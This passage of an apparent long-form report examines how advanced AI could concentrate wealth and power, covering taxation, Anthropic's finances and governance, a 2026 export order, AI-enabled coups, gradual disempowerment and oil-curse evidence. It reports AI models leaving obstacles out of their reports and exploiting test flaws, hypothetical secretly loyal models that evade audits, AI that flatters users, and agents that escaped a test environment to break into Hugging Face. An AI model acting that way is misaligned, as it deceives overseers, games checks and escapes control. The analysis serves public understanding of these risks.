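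Korinek and Lockwood would use taxes on capital, robots and computing hardware only as a backup at this stage, because these taxes discourage investment. Albrecht goes further and argues that workers would end up paying for them. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means a project has to earn 10% before tax. Companies drop projects that would have earned less than 10%, so workers have fewer machines and produce and earn less.

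That argument is good while machines make workers more productive, but it fails in the simple economy of 100 people and 900 units of compute, where each person earns $1 no matter how many machines there are. In that economy, a 10% tax on the income from compute would raise $90 and nearly double what someone without capital has to live on. Zvi likewise expects that a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy. The tax would still leave enormous inequality, which Trammell and Patel want to prevent.

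Capital flight is harder to deal with. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax on capital. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a return of 5% a year, the investor would have to redirect new investment for around a decade before the low-tax country had twice as much of their capital as the other. At a return of 100%, it would take a year. Robots could also work in places with few people, or in international waters. A country that refused to join a global tax could attract so much capital that it outgrew the rest, so sanctions against it might not work.

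Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other rents, meaning returns above what investors need to invest. But a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which is 5% of income and not enough to support a population without wages. Monopoly profits in AI could be much larger, though tax officials would struggle to distinguish them from the returns on a risky investment that paid off.

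Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they earn. Little of the output would then reach human consumers, so a consumption tax would raise little, and most of the revenue would have to come from a tax on the AI systems' capital. The best rate depends on how patient people are, because a higher tax gives them more now but leaves less capital to grow. In the simplest version of the model it is about 4% a year, and with different assumptions about growth and people's preferences it rises to about 11%. Both figures assume that the government can still collect the tax from the AI systems.

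### Owning a share

A government could own some capital instead of taxing it. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Korinek and Lockwood discuss sovereign wealth funds that invest in AI, "universal basic capital" that would give everyone a stake, and windfall clauses, in which companies promise to share exceptional profits. They see these as insurance, because the stakes pay out most if AI takes over production. If a public fund owned a fifth of the 900 units in the example, it could pay each person $1.80, more than they earn from work.

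To gain much from the AI boom, a fund has to buy shares before investors expect it. After that, share prices include the expected profits, and the fund gets only an ordinary return. Private companies made up 19% of American corporate capital by Trammell and Patel's count, up from 8% in 2000, and a fund can't buy into them unless their owners agree. A windfall clause binds only the companies that sign it, and the exceptional profits might go to a company that didn't.

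Direct payments would distribute the money. In Korinek and Lockwood's model everyone gets the same amount, so even a flat tax is progressive overall. They see no reason to require work in return unless work brings benefits that people overlook, such as social ties or daily structure. These payments depend on each new government's willingness to continue them, and they usually exclude people in other countries. A dividend Congress paid to Americans, for example, would not help someone in a poor country whose labour had also lost its value.

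## Whether money and power gather in a few companies or governments

A government that wants to tax the owners of AI, or share out their profits, must be able to make them comply. That gets harder if one or two companies pull far ahead. If a few officials control the most capable systems instead, holding them to account may become impossible. So far, money has gathered in a small group of companies that supply, finance and partly own one another, though the leader within the group has changed. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could get a company to take its best models offline within a day.

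### The head start inside the company

A developer can use a new model before anyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that AI companies would first use their most advanced systems internally. It warned that hardly any rules covered this internal use, and that a company could gather power through it without outsiders noticing.

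The prediction has held so far, because staff at Anthropic and OpenAI work with models that the companies haven't released. Few university groups could afford to use agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do, which adds to the advantage.

How far a head start takes a company depends on how much faster its research goes and for how long:

lead gained = (developer's speed-up − rival's speed-up) × months until the rival has an equal model.

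Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months of private use would give its developer a month and a half of extra research compared with a rival that has no AI, but only about nine days compared with a rival whose own model makes it 1.4 times as fast. The leading companies are probably closer to the second case, because they all use agents heavily. A university is closer to the first.

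Precautions can lengthen the time a developer keeps a new model private. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for testing new models, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Developers can offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. This gives officials time to find dangers, but the developer can use the model for its own research in the meantime.

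Companies also face commercial pressure to use the head start. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock market filing as a claim that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Anthropic warned in an amended filing that AI could speed up model development beyond the pace at which the company can develop and test safeguards, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports. Anthropic added that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

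A company that depends less on its staff has fewer people who can stop it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. Staff could use the same threat to oppose a leader, but it would be weaker if AI agents could carry on with most of the research. Agents can't do that yet, since people still supply most of the key ideas at OpenAI.

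### From revenue to compute

Anthropic's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $81 billion on 31 October 2026, up $10 billion in a month. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports the figure from Anthropic's own filing, and companies face serious legal risk if they misstate such numbers to investors.

The figures for OpenAI are much less reliable. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a source told Reuters that OpenAI had reported revenue of $50 billion to investors in October and projected $70 billion by the end of the year. But Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources. Unless the two figures are based on different definitions of revenue, one of them is wrong. Anthropic earns about 1.6 times as much as OpenAI on the lower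 figure and about 1.2 times as much on the higher one.

Much of this money pays for computing power. Anthropic took in $1.70 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Some of that compute served customers and some went into new models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with much of the spending running through 2045. Of that total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, which equals 87% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October.

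Anthropic's public share sale and a private placement brought in $107.3 billion in November, more than any earlier listing. A newcomer would have to raise similar sums with nothing to sell, so the revenue loop favours companies that already have customers.

The commitments are also a risk to Anthropic, because it owes the same amount even if its growth slows. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It also warned investors that its infrastructure partners rely on outside credit and might deliver capacity late, or not at all, if they could no longer get that credit.

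The largest investors in AI are big technology companies, not the laboratories. Tom's Hardware counted about $725 billion in 2026 investment plans at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta after their first-quarter results. That is more than five times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, using the lower figure for OpenAI. Not all of the planned investment is for AI, but a laboratory that needs data centres has few other suppliers.

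The suppliers have also become investors. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought the shares in Anthropic's private placement, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it. Some of these suppliers can profit from AI whichever laboratory leads, because if Anthropic fell behind, they would lose money on their shares but could sell the same chips to whoever had overtaken it.

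### Who owns Anthropic and who controls it

Anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy shares in Anthropic since 19 November, but those shares carry almost no control over the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, two of which each consist of a single share with no claim on profits.

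| Holder | Financial stake | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | About 10% | A special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Holders of ordinary shares | The same rights to profit as the founders' ordinary shares | At most 49.9% of the vote on most matters, all together |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Shares with full financial rights | No votes on those shares, except where the law requires them |

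Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so four of the seven can decide. If they can't form a majority, the share follows the split among ordinary shareholders. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

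In October, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. The trustees and founders, eleven people in total, can together choose the entire board. The trust is supposed to protect Anthropic's public mission, but Mowshowitz thinks it serves good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and points out that founders and employees together can overrule it.

This arrangement could help safety, because investors who wanted faster growth couldn't force the founders to race. It would also let the founders race when everyone else wanted them to slow down. The outcome depends on the judgement of a few people whom outsiders can't replace. The special share expires once the number of founders in their joint company has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no such limit. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president,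 Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

OpenAI also separates money from control, though its structure is different. When it reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation had the right to appoint the company's directors and held a stake of about 26%, while Microsoft held about 27%. Later investment has probably reduced both stakes.

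### What spreads the gains

Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, an investment firm that put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, expects that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". His firm stands to profit if he is right. The record so far only partly supports his view, because no company has kept the lead for long.

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's. By October 2026, Anthropic was ahead on either estimate of OpenAI's revenue, but OpenAI had already won back some customers. According to Ramp, a company that tracks business expenses, GPT-6 Astra received about 13% of enterprise AI spending in September and Claude Fable about 8%. These figures cover single models and only Ramp's customers, so they don't measure the whole market, but they suggest buyers switch quickly when a better model comes out.

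Investors don't seem sure that any AI company's lead will last. Within about six weeks, prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's fair value fell from as much as $2 trillion to as little as $1.1 trillion. At the end of its first day of trading, the company was valued at about $1.27 trillion based on the shares then outstanding, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

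Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much the leading companies can charge. They trail the best closed models by roughly four months, or about 4.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent pace of 14 points a year. If progress at the frontier doubled in speed and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow to 9.3 points. Staff at the leading companies are further ahead because they can use models before release. If they do so for three months, they are about seven months ahead of someone who depends on open-weight models.

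For many ordinary jobs, seven months may not matter. A survey by the consultancy Capgemini found that 59% of executives at large companies planned to use open-weight models more over the next year, because AI was costing more than they had budgeted. These companies may not follow through, but a credible threat to switch can still bring down prices. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them again.

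Customers appear to keep much of the benefit for now. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was about −3%, or 11% on the company's adjusted measure. If a software firm pays $100,000 for agents that save it $300,000 of work, the firm gains $200,000 while Anthropic earns little or nothing after its costs. Competition may force the firm to pass some of its saving on to its customers. Anthropic's share of the benefit could grow. Investors who value the company at over a trillion dollars despite its operating loss must expect it to keep much more later.

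None of these forces gives outsiders a say in what the leading companies build. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, wants to rely less on Claude as it develops its own AI, which would move money from one large company to another. Three companies that take turns in the lead are much better for buyers than a monopoly, but they could still make the most important decisions among themselves.

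### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Money alone has rarely been enough to take over a country, because soldiers have to fight and officials have to carry out orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Their online summary, *AI-enabled coups*, names leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that one could happen even in an established democracy.

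When AI systems replace people whose help a plot needs, fewer people are left who might refuse or warn someone. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the plot succeeds about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). If AI systems that always obey replace 45 of them, it succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Real people wait to see what others do, so these figures are only illustrative.

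Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. In one of them, an army or a government could replace staff who would have refused an illegal order with AI systems that obey its leader instead of the law. This loyalty might be open, since the leader could present it as ordinary obedience to the chain of command.

Someone with enough access to training could also make a model secretly loyal to them while it behaved normally in every test. Recursive automation makes this worse, because a model that helps build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. Years later, a government might buy a system without knowing that it served someone else.

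The remaining danger is that a few senior people in an AI company or a government could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to gain enough power to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a company's lead over other companies from the concentration of access inside the company. Automated research could widen the lead and concentrate access further, because fewer employees would know what the best system is doing.

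### Safeguards and doubts

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to make and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

The rule against misuse could be more powerful than it sounds, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. A plotter can dismiss a few officers who refuse to help with a coup, but if a model reliably refused, every copy would refuse. This similarity also makes it dangerous if someone changes the rule, since the change could affect every copy. A company's leader may be able to order that change, so other people have to control the training process and be able to see what has changed.

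A secretly loyal model would behave well when tested, so an audit could miss it. If another AI system does the audit, it may share the model's blind spots, or even its secret loyalty if the same person tampered with both. An outside auditor with access to the company's training records would be harder to deceive.

Buying AI systems from several providers stops any one company from controlling a government through its software, but it also makes it easier for the government to replace a company that refuses an improper request. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Such a refusal has much less effect if another provider agrees to those uses.

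There are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is near. The AI systems the argument assumes don't exist yet. Cyberattacks and clever plans can't hold a capital city without soldiers or robots, and building a robot army takes factories, materials and time. Other governments and companies would also have strong AI, and a lead of a few weeks would probably not be enough to defeat them. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether automated research creates a much larger lead.

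A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotter couldn't easily use people to keep them under control. Today's models leave obstacles out of their reports and exploit flaws in their tests, so a plotter couldn't rely on them. That may put off a careful plotter, but a reckless one could do enormous damage. The safeguards are justified even without a precise estimate of the probability of a coup, since most of them can be in place long before AI is capable enough to make one possible.

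### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public, while Mythos, which is better at finding security flaws, went only to selected organisations. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company that both models were now subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*).

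The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals immediately. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI, in a report carried by Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

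The general reason was national security. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, writes that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. But Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department never explained the controls, and that Anthropic still hadn't learned the reason when the controls ended.

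Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the export order was purely about safeguards or partly about an existing dispute between the government and Anthropic. After Anthropic refused the military uses, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which barred contractors from using its AI in their work for the military. A federal court in California ruled in August that this label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The ruling did not concern the export order.

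In late June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, following a Commerce Department review. Anthropic said it had put safeguards in place. It also gave designated government partners more early access to its models and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rank the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

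In the short run, the state had more power than the companies. Anthropic complied the same day, and the founders' control of shareholder votes did not help them. The government did not always need a formal order, since OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request.

The government's power over what happens inside a laboratory is less clear. Officials could switch off a product, but they needed Anthropic's engineers to make it safer. An order about who may use a model doesn't stop its developer from training the next one. If a government restricts outside access but not internal research, it may even increase the developer's head start, which it should be worried about.

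Early access for officials has a similar drawback. The government can't oversee a model it has never seen, but an intelligence agency that gets a powerful system weeks before the public has the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Courts, legislators and independent experts would need to know how officials use that access. Voters in a democracy can at least remove the politicians responsible, but not Anthropic's founders. Customers outside the United States can remove neither, and in June they lost both models because of a decision they had no part in.

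## How people could lose influence without anyone seizing power

People could also lose their influence over companies and governments without a coup, and without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through many separate decisions to replace people with AI, most of them made for ordinary reasons such as cost. People might stay numerous and well off while their wishes have less and less effect on what institutions do.

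*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, heavy dependence on AI is not enough. A city depends completely on its electricity supply, but its residents can still elect a council that changes the supplier.

### What institutions need from people

The argument starts with why economies and states serve people at all. One reason is that people control them directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who described how European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and men to fight wars.

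Being needed has never guaranteed people decent treatment, since slave-owners needed the work of the people they enslaved. People also need legal rights and organisation to be able to withhold their work. But if an institution needs nothing from people, those rights are much harder to defend.

The second premise is a forecast that AI will replace people in almost every role, including advising, managing and making art. In 2026, AI models still do worse than Epoch AI's staff at ordinary office research.

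Third, competition rewards whoever relies on people least. A company whose managers check every AI decision will be slower than a rival that skips the checks, and armies and governments face similar pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that dependence on AI reinforces itself, because once AI sets the pace, people need more AI to keep up and lose the skills they would need to take over again.

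How fast competition works depends on the size of the advantage. If companies without human checks start with 1% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while the others grow by 5%, then

years until they have half the market = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99.

If they grow by 20% a year, it takes about 34 years. Companies also copy successful rivals, so the change could come much sooner. But if the advantage is small, there might be decades to react.

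In the last step, losses in one area cause losses in others. If voters want a law to protect jobs, companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits on fighting it, and if they win, they will have more money for the next fight. Culture could change too. In the past, a movement whose ideas made its followers unproductive, or killed them, tended to lose out to other movements. Such a movement could thrive anyway if AI could earn its money and spread its message.

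*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop inside government. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions and eventually can't challenge the results, although they can still vote.

Each of these links is plausible, but their strength is unknown. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people who feel threatened also organise to resist, and public attitudes can change suddenly. Resistance might fail, but leaving it out makes the decline look more inevitable than it is.

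### Why obedient AI might not prevent it

People could lose influence even if every AI system does what it is asked. Suppose a manager asks one system to cut costs, a minister asks another to attract investment, and a party leader asks a third for campaign messages that voters will like. The first system replaces staff, the second drafts tax breaks for data centres, and the third finds a way to make both popular. All three people get what they asked for, but they might have rejected the combined result if they had seen it in advance.

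Even if every AI system obeys its operator, a manager who holds back on automation can lose customers to a competitor who doesn't. And if a ministry already neglects the public, an obedient AI system will help it do so more efficiently. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system do what its operator wants, which is the aim of most alignment research, can't by itself prevent the loss of human influence.

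*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, replies that honest and highly capable AI would warn leaders where their decisions were heading and help them cooperate. It also argues that handing decisions to such AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent. The point about warnings is strong if a few governments and companies can stop the process, but weaker if millions of businesses must all hold back, because each can believe the warning and still lose money by acting on it first. Overfishing is the same kind of problem, because a crew that stays in port leaves its fish to the other boats.

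### AI income and oil income

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a narrower argument about incentives. They say that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the powerful through votes or revolt. A government that lives on oil money has less of the first incentive, since it can fund itself without good schools or a productive population, and many oil-rich countries have governed their people badly. They call the same problem the "intelligence curse" when the income comes from AI instead of oil.

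Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil states still need some workers, and because the oil will run out one day, they have a reason to develop other industries. A government that relied on AI would not need those workers or have that reason to diversify. Drago and Laine also argue that parents may well keep wanting human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no financial reason to pay for the school.

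Governments with oil money don't always neglect their people. *The Intelligence Curse* itself cites a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Oman's record hardly fits that description.

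Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear a revolt spend money to prevent one. Drago and Laine accept this for the Gulf monarchies but doubt that it would hold with advanced AI, because surveillance could expose nearly every threat and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. If they are right, AI would remove both of a government's reasons to care about people who can't vote it out.

### What oil has done to democracy

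*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) is the best-known test of the oil argument and uses data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. A country as reliant on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. Farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly, so the difference supports the idea that a government's need for its people matters.

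The damage to democracy was much greater in poor countries. Ross used his results to predict the effect of finding an oil field worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people. After five years, the country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if its income had been $800 per person, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. Ross saw no harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

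Taxes explain only part of the effect of oil, which shrank by 17% when Ross took account of the share of revenue each government raised from taxes. He also counted taxes on company profits among the taxes that go with democracy, so a government that taxed AI companies would have looked more like an ordinary democracy in his data than like an oil state. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the profits in his data came from companies that needed workers.

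Countries with oil also differ from countries without it in history and culture, which could explain the result. A stricter method compares each country only with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant with this method. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) applied such methods to data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resources to harm democracy.

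In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as producers, or five times as often when only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person counted as producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil money. Foreign companies kept most of it until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts.

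This explanation is convincing because it accounts for both results, but it complicates the comparison with AI. AI companies now keep their own income, much as oil companies did before the 1970s, so the government does not yet depend on AI for its revenue. A heavy tax on AI would help people who had lost their wages, but it would also give the government the kind of income that helped rulers of oil states ignore their people. Paying the money directly to citizens and then taxing them would formally keep them as taxpayers, but the money would still come from the same few companies.

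The oil evidence is also mainly about countries that were already dictatorships and stayed that way. A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This evidence is less useful for judging whether an established democracy would decay if it stopped needing its people's work.

Norway is the hopeful case. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine take this as proof that good institutions can break the curse, though they doubt that many countries could copy it. A reader commenting on *the intelligence curse an essay series* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. Another problem with using Norway as a model for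 a world of AI is that only about 30% of its state revenue comes from oil, so its government still depends heavily on people who work.

### Why elites extended the vote

Votes alone may not protect people whose work nobody needs. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people mainly to prevent revolution, which suggests that an argument for fairness would not have been enough.

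Elites could have offered money instead of the vote, but they couldn't credibly promise to keep paying it. Suppose a revolution would be worth $5 a year to each worker. Elites might pay each worker $20 in a year of unrest, but if unrest comes only once every ten years, that averages $2 a year, and workers do better by revolting while they can. A vote worth $6 a year to each worker is better than revolting, and workers keep it after the unrest ends.

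On this account, the vote turned a temporary threat of revolt into lasting power, so an elite with no reason to fear revolt would have had little reason to share power. Such an elite might still be unable to take the vote away once people had it, because laws, courts and habits have grown up around voting, and many politicians owe their jobs to it. People in dictatorships would be worse off, since they have no vote to keep. If AI made revolt hopeless, they would lose the main pressure that won the vote elsewhere.

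### A government that stops living on wages

Suppose a democracy raises $100 billion a year in taxes: $60 billion on wages, $30 billion on spending and $10 billion on company profits. At this point its citizens can withhold almost everything the government needs. A month-long general strike would cost the government $5 billion in wage taxes, close the hospitals and stop the trains.

Over twenty years, AI takes over most paid work. Taxes on wages now raise $10 billion a year, taxes on spending still raise $30 billion, and three AI companies pay $20 billion each. The same strike would cost about $0.8 billion, and most services would continue. If one of the AI companies left the country, the government would lose as much each year as wage taxes raise in two, so ministers of every party would have a strong reason to listen to that company.

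Citizens can still refuse to buy things, but this puts little pressure on the government. Many of them now live on government payments, so the taxes on their spending mostly return money that the government has just paid out. A boycott could hurt a company that sells to the public, but it would barely affect one that sells mainly to other AI-run businesses. Communities could do more by refusing permission for data centres. Local opposition has already blocked some in the United States.

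The government next automates its tax offices, police and much of its army, replacing officials who could have refused an illegal order. Citizens can still vote, and their votes matter a great deal as long as the winners can control the companies. The American order of June 2026 showed that a government can force an AI company to act within a day, even one it expects tax revenue from. A party that wins by promising to share the income from AI could therefore keep its promise.

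The danger comes if a government loses an election and refuses to leave, or slowly makes elections less fair. In the first version of this country, workers could strike and officials could refuse to cooperate. In the last version, the result depends on judges and the people who control the government's AI systems. Those people may well respect the election, but the public would have much less power to make them do so.

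### Retired people, owners and AI representatives

Retired people show that a group can keep political influence without working or going on strike. The Political Quarterly describes how the prospect of a tax on property wealth to pay for social care contributed to Theresa May losing her majority in the 2017 British election. The Spinoff reports that retirement issues, including how soon retirement villages must refund residents who leave, are shaping an election in New Zealand.

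This is good evidence that votes matter in their own right. But pensioners live in countries that depend on workers, who have reason to defend pensions because they expect to retire too. If nobody's work were needed, pensioners would lose those allies, so the example can't show how a whole population without economic value would fare.

Property ownership is the most direct answer to the economic part of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems don't own anything, all the income they produce goes to people. If they did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its economic power. But it does little to show that most people would keep theirs, because a small minority own most of the shares, and the same notes predict that economic power will become much more concentrated.

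People might also use AI to defend their interests. A personal AI representative could read every bill, explain who would gain from it and help millions of voters act together. That would remove a weakness of democracy, since few people have time to follow what their government does. But someone else would probably train and run the representative, and a wealthy company could afford a better one. Even an excellent representative would also need something to offer or withhold on its client's behalf.

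*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the hardest objection, which is that it is unclear how competition could leave presidents and the heads of AI companies powerless if their AI is honest and does what they want. These leaders are few, would see the danger, and could agree to stop. The notes' guess is that everyone losing power despite obedient AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among people, or a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful aims.

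The same notes contain an attempt at the best case for the opposite view. In this scenario, about twenty leading companies compete to sell AI that sometimes pursues its own preferences but doesn't try to take over. Users get used to this, and most come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down what they are losing. People who object use less AI, so they fall behind and have less say. The scenario is coherent, but it depends on AI having its own aims, so it doesn't show that perfectly obedient AI could disempower everyone.

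The objection therefore refutes the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but most people would still face a serious danger. Someone with no job, no capital and a vote that nobody has to respect gains little from a few owners still being human.

Critics also hope that a gradual problem will leave time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a reason to worry about waiting, because people lose the means to respond as the process goes on. Workers can bargain most effectively while institutions still need them, but that is also when the evidence of a problem is weakest.

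### Has it begun?

Drago and Laine say a clear warning sign is a rich country's sources of revenue starting to look like an oil state's. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets 75% of its revenue from oil.

No rich country is close to funding its government mainly from AI. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of at most about $150 billion in autumn 2026, while the United States raises roughly $7.5 trillion a year in taxes. Even if the US government took all of the two companies' revenue, including what foreign customers pay, it would replace only about 2% of its tax revenue. Chip and cloud companies make much larger profits, so a shift towards relying on AI for public revenue would probably show up first in the taxes they pay.

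Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching a wider range of measures, such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that it produces, and its part in writing laws. These measures can show that AI is doing more, but not that people have less influence. A minister who uses AI to draft a law and then rewrites half of it has not lost any influence. Stronger evidence of a loss would be that people tried to reverse a decision and failed because they no longer understood the system or couldn't run it without AI.

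*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version of the process as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI to job losses and finally to people being unable to afford basic necessities. The flowchart can help a government decide which steps to monitor, but it can't show how likely each step is or how quickly it would happen. The evidence on whether AI use leads to job losses is still disputed, even for young workers.

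The early signs of lost influence may appear in how people use AI rather than in tax records. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with AI for patterns that could weaken users' control over their own beliefs, values and actions. It treats ordinary deference to AI as harmless in itself. These patterns matter to the larger argument because people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while their work reflects their human members' values less and less, the economy could drift away from what people want, even with a person on every team.

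AI companies offer the clearest small-scale example of the competitive step. Anthropic has handed part of its code review to AI, and a smaller share of its technical hires are now junior. Its staff can still change this arrangement, so they have not permanently lost control. No evidence so far shows that a government has become less responsive to its citizens because it no longer needs their work.

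## The pauses of 2026 and the proposals to slow automated AI research

People at AI companies can still stop their agents, and in 2026 they did several times. OpenAI paused some of its training in July and again in September, and in November Anthropic postponed the training of its next large model. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. Most proposals for slowing AI research would let outsiders take part in those decisions, or at least check them.

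### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. It announced this on 21 July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

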